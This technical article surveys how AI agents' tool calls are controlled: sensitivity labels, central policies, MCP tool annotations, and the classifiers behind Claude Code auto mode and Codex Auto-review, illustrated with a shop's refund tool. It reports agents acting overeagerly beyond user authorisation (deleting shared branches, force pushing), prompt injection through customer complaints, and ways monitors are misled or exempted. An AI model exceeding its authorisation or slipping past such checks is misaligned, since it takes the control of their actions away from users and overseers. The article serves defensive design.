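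Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is now an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents. By default, FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the shop's programmer forgets to label the tool that reads customer files, the agent can email their contents to anyone without triggering a check. Microsoft asked developers whether the defaults should be stricter. Stricter defaults would almost certainly be better for a shop, though every forgotten label would then cause unnecessary approvals.

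### Central rules for allow, ask and deny

The shop also needs rules about actions. With a central policy engine, its administrator can write these once for every agent. Reading from the top and applying the first line that fits, the rules for the support agent might be:

```
deny    refund       if the card is not the one that paid
ask     refund       if the amount is over 100 euros
allow   refund       otherwise
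ask     send_email   if a recipient may not read the text
allow   send_email   otherwise
deny    every other call that changes something
allow   every other call
```

The 40-euro refund now goes through and the 4,000-euro one waits for a person. To decide this, the engine needs the amount from the call, the original card from the payment records, and the list of permitted readers from the labels.

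Microsoft's prototype for MCP works this way, with policies written in Rego, a language for access rules. Before an agent posts to a Teams channel, the engine fetches the list of members and compares it with the people allowed to read the message. If some members aren't allowed to read it, the engine names them and asks the user to approve the message. But if the agent has read only trusted data, the policy allows the message without this check, on the assumption that the user intended it. The policy stops an attacker from causing a leak but doesn't stop the model from causing one by mistake. Kim and colleagues use the same exception in their tests and note that removing it would catch such mistakes but require more approvals.

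A gateway is a natural place to enforce central rules. If the shop lowers the limit from 100 euros to 50 there, the change applies to every host that connects through it. Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that adds labels and policies to tool servers whose publishers didn't plan for them. A gateway doesn't see the conversation, so the host has to send the current label with each call, and Microsoft's prototype uses MCP's metadata field for this. Host support is limited. In GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, it is experimental and covers selected tools from one server. Proposals to add sensitivity fields to MCP itself would give hosts and servers a common format.

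The gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it. If an employee installs a tool server on a laptop and connects it directly, the shop's rules don't apply. Some hosts accept central settings directly. For example, Claude Code's auto mode accepts an organisation's list of trusted repositories and services.

AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's standard for authorization queries, lets the shop buy the gateway from one company and the policy engine from another. For the larger refund, the gateway could send this:

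```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "amount": 4000 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4417" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent", "label": "Confidential" }
}
```

The shop has to set up both products to handle "amount", "agent" and "label", which are its own additions. Since the answer can only be yes or no, the engine has to express "ask" as a refusal with an explanation that the gateway recognises as a request for approval. A gateway that doesn't recognise the explanation will block the refund, which is safe but leaves the customer waiting.

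Official guidance for deployers is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software agents, which proposes a demonstration project and imposes no duties. NIST asks organisations how they would identify each agent, limit it to the access it needs when nobody can predict all its actions, link its actions to the person it works for, and keep records that can be relied on afterwards. A shop that took these questions seriously probably could not let its support agent use an employee's account with all of that employee's rights.

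### Where labels and rules break down

One objection is that labels rate data rather than actions. Both refunds draw on the same file, so they get the same label. Deleting the shop's public price list involves only Public data but could stop sales for a day. Central rules can cover such cases, but then the shop is rating individual tools and arguments, so it needs to know what each tool does. The publisher has much of that knowledge.

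Labels also work only if every program that reads the file enforces them. In early 2026, a bug let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled Confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where companies had DLP policies to prevent it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and reports that inboxes were unaffected. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* reports that Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began to deploy a fix in early February, but did not disclose how many customers the bug affected.

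Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that its data protection policies "remained intact". The confirmed failure is therefore that Copilot processed emails it should have skipped. None of these reports documents one person's email reaching somebody else. Still, the affected companies had applied the label and written the rule, and had no way to make Copilot follow it.

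Microsoft documents other gaps that are part of the design. A Confidential label on a Teams group doesn't carry over to the messages in it. Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data that arrives through plugins or connectors from outside services, where a small shop may well keep its customer files. Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels, checks the rights of the person who asks but not everyone else's in the channel. It can therefore summarise a file in front of people who aren't allowed to open it, though it warns the person asking.

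Much data has no label, and for that data Copilot relies on ordinary file permissions. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' concern that these permissions let employees see far more than they should. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date. The control would apply to files that software has already classified as sensitive, so its effectiveness depends on how good that classification is.

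A company can instead require its staff to label everything. Microsoft warns that without training this leads to inaccurate labels, and that labelling becomes noticeably less effective when users have more than five main labels. A shop can't record much about order 4417 with only five labels, but if it offers fifty, its staff will probably give most files the first label in the menu.

Policies also need upkeep. When an administrator edits a label, files that already have it keep the old version, so a shop that removes the EXTRACT right from the Confidential label to keep agents out has to deal with its old files separately. For each new tool server behind Microsoft's gateway, someone has to describe the format of every tool's results, write a function that passes labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy. A large company can assign staff to this, but a shop with six employees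 is more likely to allow everything after complaints that the agent has stopped working.

Someone who uses an agent at home has no administrator and probably no labels. Microsoft's post suggests a fallback for tools without a policy of their own, which would suit such users too. The software could allow a tool that only reads from a closed system and ask before running a destructive one. It would distinguish between them using the tool's annotations, which come from the publisher.

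## The tool publisher declares the level in the tool's description

Suppose the outside developer had given the shop a tool called resolve_complaint, which refunds the customer, closes the complaint and deletes any photos the customer sent. The payment company would receive only the refund request. The shop's administrator could judge the tool by little more than its name. The developer knows about all three effects and can fill in one field to warn every host that the tool deletes things.

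Labelling by publishers also saves a lot of work. If 50 hosts each had to rate the same 1,000 tools, they would make 50,000 judgements, many of them guesses from names like "sync" or "archive". The publishers would need to make only 1,000. Their labels also cover local tools and home users, which permissions and company policies largely miss. Because the label arrives with the list of tools, a host can leave out a dangerous tool before the model can pick it.

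This depends on hosts and publishers giving the labels the same meaning, which they can't do with OAuth scopes. Two older systems had some success in giving labels a shared meaning.

### HTTP methods and the consequential flag

Every request over HTTP, the protocol of the web, names a method. GET fetches a resource, POST submits data, PUT stores or replaces a resource, and DELETE removes one. The 1997 standard, as reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, calls GET and HEAD "safe" because by convention they only retrieve information. A browser can warn the user before it sends a request with any other method.

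In HTTP, "safe" describes what the client requests, but the server may still do other things. For example, clicking an advertisement sends a safe request but often charges the advertiser. Search engines' crawlers and small scripts rely on this convention to make requests without accidentally causing damage, according to a post by thoughtbot, a software consultancy. HTTP doesn't enforce the convention, so if a programmer makes a link that deletes a record through GET, a crawler that follows the link will delete the record.

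The methods are also coarse, since many APIs use POST both for long searches and for changes such as refunds. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) points out that a client can't recognise such a search as safe without specific knowledge of the server. The standard, published in June, adds a method called QUERY for read-only requests that carry a body.

OpenAI let publishers correct the method's verdict. GPT Actions connect ChatGPT to outside APIs through an OpenAPI description, a file that lists an API's operations in a standard format. A developer can add the field x-openai-isConsequential to any operation. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* give the effect of each value:

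| Value | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| true | Asks the user before every call and offers no "always allow" button |
| false | Offers the "always allow" button |
| Missing | Treats GET operations as false and all others as true |

OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. If the flag is missing, the default follows HTTP's distinction, so an API still gets a sensible rating when its developer doesn't know about the flag. Microsoft uses a similar default for API plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which normally offers "always allow" for GET but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE.

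The flag also let developers remove confirmation prompts. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one developer complained that confirmations ruined voice conversations. Another reported that setting the flag to false had worked. Neither seems to have discussed whether the actions were inconsequential.

### The four MCP hints

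MCP replaces the single flag with four true-or-false hints, which it calls tool annotations. The Model Context Protocol blog lists a default for each and an example of what a client might do with it:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | true | Show a warning before the call |
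| idempotentHint | A repeated call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It interacts with outside entities | true | Check the result for untrusted content |

The second and third hints are meaningful only if the tool isn't read-only, according to the documentation of Phantom MCP's *Phantom.Tool.Annotation*. The last hint also matters after the call, because a tool that reaches the outside world may return text that an attacker wrote.

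Under these defaults, a host assumes that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with external entities. MCP's designers made the hints optional to keep publishing easy, so a missing hint can mean that the publisher forgot, didn't know or didn't care. If a host treats a harmless tool as dangerous, the user has to answer an unnecessary prompt. If it treats a dangerous tool as harmless, the user can lose a file. The cautious defaults also give publishers a reason to label their tools, since users will complain about the prompts, whereas the permissive defaults in FIDES give programmers no such reason.

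Changing any hint from its default makes a tool look safer. A publisher can therefore use the hints to lower a tool's risk rating but not to raise it above that of an unlabelled tool, at least in a host that follows the defaults.

### A label for the refund tool

The outside developer might describe the refund tool like this, leaving aside the schema of its arguments:

```
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pays back all or part of an order.",
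  "annotations": {
    "title": "Refund an order",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

A host may infer from these values that it should ask before the call, that it shouldn't repeat the call after a timeout, and that the reply may contain an outsider's text. It can't infer anything about the amount, so it treats 40 euros and 4,000 euros the same. All four values are also the defaults, so a host that applies the defaults would treat the tool the same way if the developer had declared none of them.

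Two of the values are debatable. A refund adds a transaction and doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so a developer who takes MCP's wording literally could set destructiveHint to false. The tool is still destructive by Yao and colleagues' test. The right value for idempotentHint depends on whether the tool server recognises and ignores repeated requests. If it does, the developer can set the hint to true.

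Even people who write guides to the hints can misapply them. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* lists a delete_user tool as not idempotent because "Deleting twice is not the same as deleting once". But a second attempt to delete the same user normally changes nothing, so the tool is idempotent. The same list marks a tool that sends a webhook, an automatic message to another program, as safe to repeat. Whether it is safe depends on the receiving program, which may well issue a refund each time it gets the message.

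### The dispute over untrusted hints

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change that added the hints to MCP's March 2025 version, according to MCP Blog (2026). During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title. Ignoring even the title makes some sense, because if a tool that makes refunds is titled "Look up an order", an employee who sees the prompt may approve it without checking what it does.

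They settled on a compromise in which MCP calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Clients judge for themselves how far to rely on a particular server's annotations, using whatever they know about its publisher. The official Java kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, warning clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

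The compromise does not specify how a server becomes trusted. The MCP maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. If an employee installs a refund tool from the first search result, those clients trust its labels as much as they would the payment company's own. An organisation that runs its own tool servers behind a login has much better reason to trust them, but few clients distinguish between the two cases.

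Hosmer's rule also seems too strict for warnings. If an unknown publisher marks a tool as destructive, the host loses almost nothing by adding a confirmation prompt, even if the label is false. A host could therefore act on warnings from any publisher and accept labels that reduce scrutiny only from publishers it has reason to trust.

### How Codex CLI decides whether to prompt

In 39 of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, a destructive hint made no difference. One exception is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Yao and colleagues traced its default rule in the source code. Codex prompts before an MCP call unless the publisher has labelled the tool in one of two ways:

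- read-only and not destructive, or
- non-destructive and closed-world, meaning that openWorldHint is false.

If the shop's agent ran in Codex, the rule would give these results:

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | openWorldHint | Does Codex prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's file | true | false | false | No |
| Add an internal note to the order | false | false | false | No |
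| Email the customer | false | false | true | Yes |
| Refund | false | true | true | Yes |
| Any tool with no annotations | blank | blank | blank | Yes |

The email shows why the rule needs more than one hint. Sending it deletes nothing, so the publisher can accurately call the tool non-destructive, but the shop can't take the email back. Codex still prompts the user because the tool reaches outsiders. It doesn't prompt for the customer's file because no hint covers confidentiality.

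OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documentation states that a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if the publisher also marked it as read-only or gave it other hints.

OpenAI adopted this rule after two earlier versions, both of which appear in a change to the Codex code, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. In the first, Codex required approval only if the publisher had explicitly declared the tool not read-only and also either destructive or open-world. The change made the destructive label sufficient by itself. Under both versions, a tool with blank hints needed no approval, which is the reverse of MCP's default, so a publisher who labelled a refund tool honestly gave users more prompts than one who left the hints blank.

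The current rule fixes this, though descriptions of it still differ. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) says that unannotated tools run without a prompt in Codex's "auto" mode. This matches the older versions but not the code that Yao and colleagues read.

Vaughan describes a stricter mode that OpenAI added in July. In "writes" mode, only tools marked read-only run without approval, so Codex would also ask before adding the internal note. It would ask again before adding the next note, because approvals don't carry over in this mode. The user can also overrule the publisher. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* documentation for Codex, users can set the approval behaviour for a whole server or a single tool. The shop could require an approval prompt for every refund, however the developer labelled the tool.

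Other hosts use fewer of the hints. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks for approval before ordinary MCP calls but not before calls to tools marked read-only. Claude Code, according to the MCP Blog, uses the hints to decide which calls it can run in parallel. This affects speed rather than approval, but a wrong label could still cause problems if two calls change the same record at once.

### What app directories require

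MCP can't make anyone fill in an optional field, but a company that runs an app directory can refuse to list tools without labels. OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT apps makes three of the four hints mandatory and leaves idempotentHint optional. It also defines them more concretely than MCP does:

- readOnlyHint means that the tool looks things up or calculates, without adding, changing or removing any data or passing it to anyone beyond ChatGPT.
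- destructiveHint means that it may delete or overwrite user data, so ChatGPT should get explicit approval first.
- openWorldHint means that it publishes content or reaches outside the user's account, so ChatGPT should summarise the impact before it asks for approval.

Anthropic's directory policy of 2025 similarly required the annotations that apply to a tool, in particular its title, readOnlyHint and destructiveHint.

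OpenAI's documentation isn't entirely consistent about its requirement. The code example just below the list of mandatory hints sets readOnlyHint but omits the other two. Omitting hints may cause unnecessary permission requests. In a forum thread, *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, a developer complained that ChatGPT had begun to ask for permission to use tools marked read-only. Someone with a similar problem had solved it by setting destructiveHint to false and adding the server again, though it isn't clear which step helped. The result would make sense if ChatGPT filled in the missing destructiveHint with MCP's default of true, although that hint shouldn't matter for a read-only tool.

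Directory rules probably get more tools labeled than MCP's encouragement has. Even MCP's own example server, which developers use as a reference, lacked a complete set of labels until *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added hints to all 18 of its tools. The maintainers merged that change in May, more than a year after the hints came out. A directory can require labels more easily than it can ensure they are true. If a tool runs on the publisher's own server, a reviewer can test it but may not be able to read its code, and the publisher can change that code later.

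### Hints that enforce nothing

The main objection to publishers' labels is that they can't stop a call. If the developer marks the refund tool as read-only and non-destructive, Codex will issue the refund without asking for approval. OpenAI tells publishers that the labels only affect how ChatGPT presents a call to the user, and that servers must still enforce their own authorization. The MCP maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

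A false label from a malicious developer would add little to the danger. The developer's tool server holds an access token for the shop's payment account, so the developer could issue refunds directly, without waiting for an agent to call the tool. Labels are more useful when the publisher is honest but the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The label is then accurate, and a confirmation prompt based on it can prevent the refund.

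Other software can also use hints to enforce rules. One example from the MCP maintainers is a policy engine that blocks open-world tools once the agent has accessed private data. For the shop, this rule would need two labels from different parties. The file's sensitivity label identifies the data as Confidential, and openWorldHint identifies the tools that could send it outside. MCP has no hint for private data yet, though there are proposals for one.

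Vaughan describes a simpler rule in Codex. If the user sets destructive_enabled to false for an app, Codex disables all of that app's tools that are marked destructive. The label is still only the publisher's claim, but the block doesn't depend on the model or on a tired employee. Software that applies such rules also has to handle missing hints, which the gateway library *smg-mcp 2.2.0* converts to the cautious defaults before it makes an approval decision.

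Publishers can also enforce the labels themselves. GitHub's tool server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on. The MCP maintainers call it the closest thing in production to filtering tools by their hints. A read-only mode is far more dependable than a hint, because the publisher knows what the code does and controls whether it runs.

None of this helps much against a publisher who is honest about most things but wants fewer prompts. The developer hears from the shop whenever a confirmation interrupts work, but may never hear about a refund that should have been stopped. Setting destructiveHint and openWorldHint to false would end the complaints from Codex users. The developer could defend the destructiveHint setting on a literal reading, and could persuade himself that the openWorldHint setting is right by treating the payment system as closed.

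A label that exempts a tool from the approval prompt can also exempt it from automatic review. Codex can send calls that need approval to an automatic reviewer, a model that assesses their risk, instead of to a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that this reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise have paused for approval. If the developer's label exempts the refund tool, the 4,000 euros go out before an employee or the reviewer has looked at the call.

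## The agent's side judges each call as it comes

Suppose an employee tells the agent to "sort out the complaint about order 4417", and the agent tries to issue a refund of 4,000 euros. The employee never mentioned a refund, and only the host can detect that. Just before the host would forward the call, an action classifier, which is a second model on the agent's side, can compare the exact refund with the instruction, the complaint and every earlier call in the session.

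A classifier can also rate actions that nobody has labelled. For example, coding agents often write new scripts, which no publisher can describe in advance.

A model that judges each call can also apply rules that fixed permission settings can't express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. An automated count found a matching built-in control for only 16.6% of these rules, and a comparison with human labels showed that this was an overestimate. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect, but a model can apply the rule as the developer wrote it.

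### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked the user before most commands and file changes. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, which sends the doubtful ones to a classifier instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the current version. A proposed action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

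1. Claude Code applies the fixed rules that the user or the organisation has set, which can allow a kind of call, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one for all Python commands. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.
2. Actions that only read run at once, and so do edits to most files inside the project folder. The user can inspect and undo such edits through version control, so a check would mostly add delay.
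3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP tools. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage goes over the same material and reasons step by step before it answers. It exists to overturn false alarms.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.

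Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only where it might change the answer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

Calls to the shop's refund tool would normally reach the classifier in step 3. The tool's publisher can instead mark it so that every call goes to the user, even if the shop has written a rule to allow the tool. Unlike MCP's ordinary hints, this mark can only add scrutiny.

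### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could use them to convince the classifier that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it.

An outsider's text enters a session mainly through tool results. Hidden instructions in the complaint may mislead the agent, but they never reach the classifier. A separate check scans incoming results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

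Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it do worse on a test set of real overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the employee never mentioned order 4417, it can't distinguish a number the agent found in a record from one the agent invented. The bigger problem for the shop is that the complaint is also a tool result, so the classifier can't distinguish a scratched lid from a missing delivery. Access to the complaint was a large part of the host's advantage over the payment company, and auto mode removes that access by design.

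It keeps the employee's instruction, which is still very useful. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, "sort out the complaint" doesn't authorise a refund of 4,000 euros, and it doesn't clearly authorise one of 40 euros either.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. It now receives the contents of CLAUDE.md. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives a report on whether any exists. Developers can also attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The shop could use such a note to tell the classifier that the customer's file is Confidential.

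When one agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent receives the assignment as a user message, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before the handover, each action during the work, and the finished report.

### Rules in plain prose

Users and administrators can give the classifier rules in ordinary sentences. Anthropic says most organisations only need to describe their environment, listing the code repositories, storage and internal services that count as inside the company. By default the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it.

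There are three further lists. For the shop they might contain:

```
hard_deny:  Never send customer files to anyone outside the shop.
soft_deny:  Don't issue refunds.
allow:      Refunds of up to 100 euros are fine.
```

Nothing the employee writes can override the hard_deny rule. The soft_deny rule blocks refunds in general, and the allow rule makes an exception for small ones. The employee can also clear a soft block with a message that specifically describes the action, such as "Refund 4,000 euros on order 4417" rather than "sort it out".

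This is more flexible than a scope and easier to write than the policy code in Microsoft's prototype, but it is less firm. An employee's personal allow rule can override the company's soft_deny rule, because Claude Code combines the lists. A company that wants an absolute ban needs a fixed deny rule, which applies before the call reaches the classifier. Auto mode ignores classifier rules in a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that allow its own commands.

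Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until they lift the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time it judges a call, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops that sentence when it shortens a long conversation to save space.

### The error rates of March 2026

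Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the release:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

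An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server. The second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

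The low false alarm rate matters because harmless calls are common. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, auto mode would stop eight dangerous ones, let about two run, and block about 40 harmless ones, so most blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable only because a block usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the session.

The 17% comes from a small sample. Anthropic doesn't give the number of misses, but 9 out of 52 is the closest fit. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage, gives:

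```
p = 9/52 = 0.173    n = 52    z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence)

centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                    = 0.196
half-width = z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.102
```

The true miss rate for actions like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This range holds only if the 52 actions are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. The company also used this set to tune the first stage, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases.

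In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

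The shop should expect the same problem. If an employee approved a 40-euro refund in the morning, the classifier might treat that as approval for a 4,000-euro refund in the afternoon. A reusable refund scope carries approval over to later refunds by design, while the classifier does so only some of the time.

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk wasn't, and auto mode missed far more than 17% of the dangerous actions. These requests are harder than average, so the result doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use, but employees often write vague requests such as "sort out the complaint".

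### Approval fatigue and the August study

An error rate is hard to interpret without an alternative to compare it with, usually a person who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March and 97% by August.

Since most prompts concern harmless commands, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users seem willing to refuse when asked about the whole job, as they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. Many have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands, often one broad enough to let almost anything run, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

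To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

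| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command whenever the tester refused it or the classifier flagged it would have caught 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This approval fatigue affects every method in which a person answers frequent prompts, including the payment company's consent pages.

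The comparison probably exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A shop owner who sees "Refund 4,000 euros" will probably check it more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to explain fully, and the drop from 17% to 5% doesn't depend on the classifier.

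Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session, and harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

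This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation of another result in the same announcement, on resistance to hidden instructions.

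In March, auto mode was a research preview for one type of subscription, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on these plans. In a terminal or VS Code, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health data. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

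### Codex and Qwen Code

In April, OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex. Auto-review depends much more on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. A separate reviewer model judges an action only if it would leave the sandbox or needs approval for another reason. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times.

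The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, so it rarely blocks actions users would allow. This is weaker evidence of safety, because people approve requests so readily. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic used real actions and the two products send different actions for review.

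The Codex reviewer receives the results of tool calls and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does. For order 4417, it could read the complaint, see that the customer mentions only a scratched lid, and refuse the 4,000 euros. Claude Code's classifier couldn't do that. But any instruction hidden in the complaint reaches the Codex reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that they don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees.

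Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a two-stage design close to Anthropic's. The first stage takes about 0.3 seconds, and the slower second stage brings the total to between three and five seconds. The main difference concerns MCP tools. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the classifier receives only the name of such a tool unless the tool's author has opted in to sharing the arguments. This keeps passwords and long documents out of the classifier, but it also means the classifier can't tell a refund of 40 euros from one of 4,000. It blocks most calls whose arguments it can't see. The suggested remedy is a fixed rule that allows the tool, but then the classifier doesn't check the tool's calls at all.

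| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the classifier or reviewer | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval | Most actions other than reads and project edits |
| Does it get the agent's explanations? | No | Yes, the visible ones | No |
| Does it get tool results? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it get the arguments of an MCP call? | Yes | Yes | Only if the tool opts in |
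| After three blocks in a row | Asks the user | Ends the agent's turn | Asks the user |

The Codex reviewer has the most useful information for a shop that wants to judge refunds by their amount and the complaint behind them, as long as the tool's label doesn't exempt the call from review.

### Models that rate tools in advance

A model can also rate each tool once, before any agent uses it. That takes much less computation than judging every call, and it could fill in ratings that publishers left out. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 6,108 tools in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*. Three AI systems rated each tool from 1 (read-only and harmless) to 5 (capable of large-scale harm), based on its name and description. The researchers kept unanimous ratings, took the median where the ratings differed by one level, and reviewed the rest themselves.

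They used the ratings to train a program that helps choose which tools to offer an agent. It scores each tool for a given request as

```
score = relevance − λ × risk
```

where the user sets λ according to how much usefulness they would give up for safety. With λ at zero, risk has no effect. With a higher value, a request to "look up order 4417" is less likely to bring up the refund tool, and the model can't misuse a tool it was never offered.

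The ratings are rough. A human expert who independently rated 150 of the tools gave the same level for 60.0% and came within one level for 77.3%. Most of the large disagreements involved tools whose descriptions left it unclear how much personal, financial or health data they could reach. The expert rated these tools as riskier. Such errors are a particular problem for the shop, whose main worries are money and customer files.

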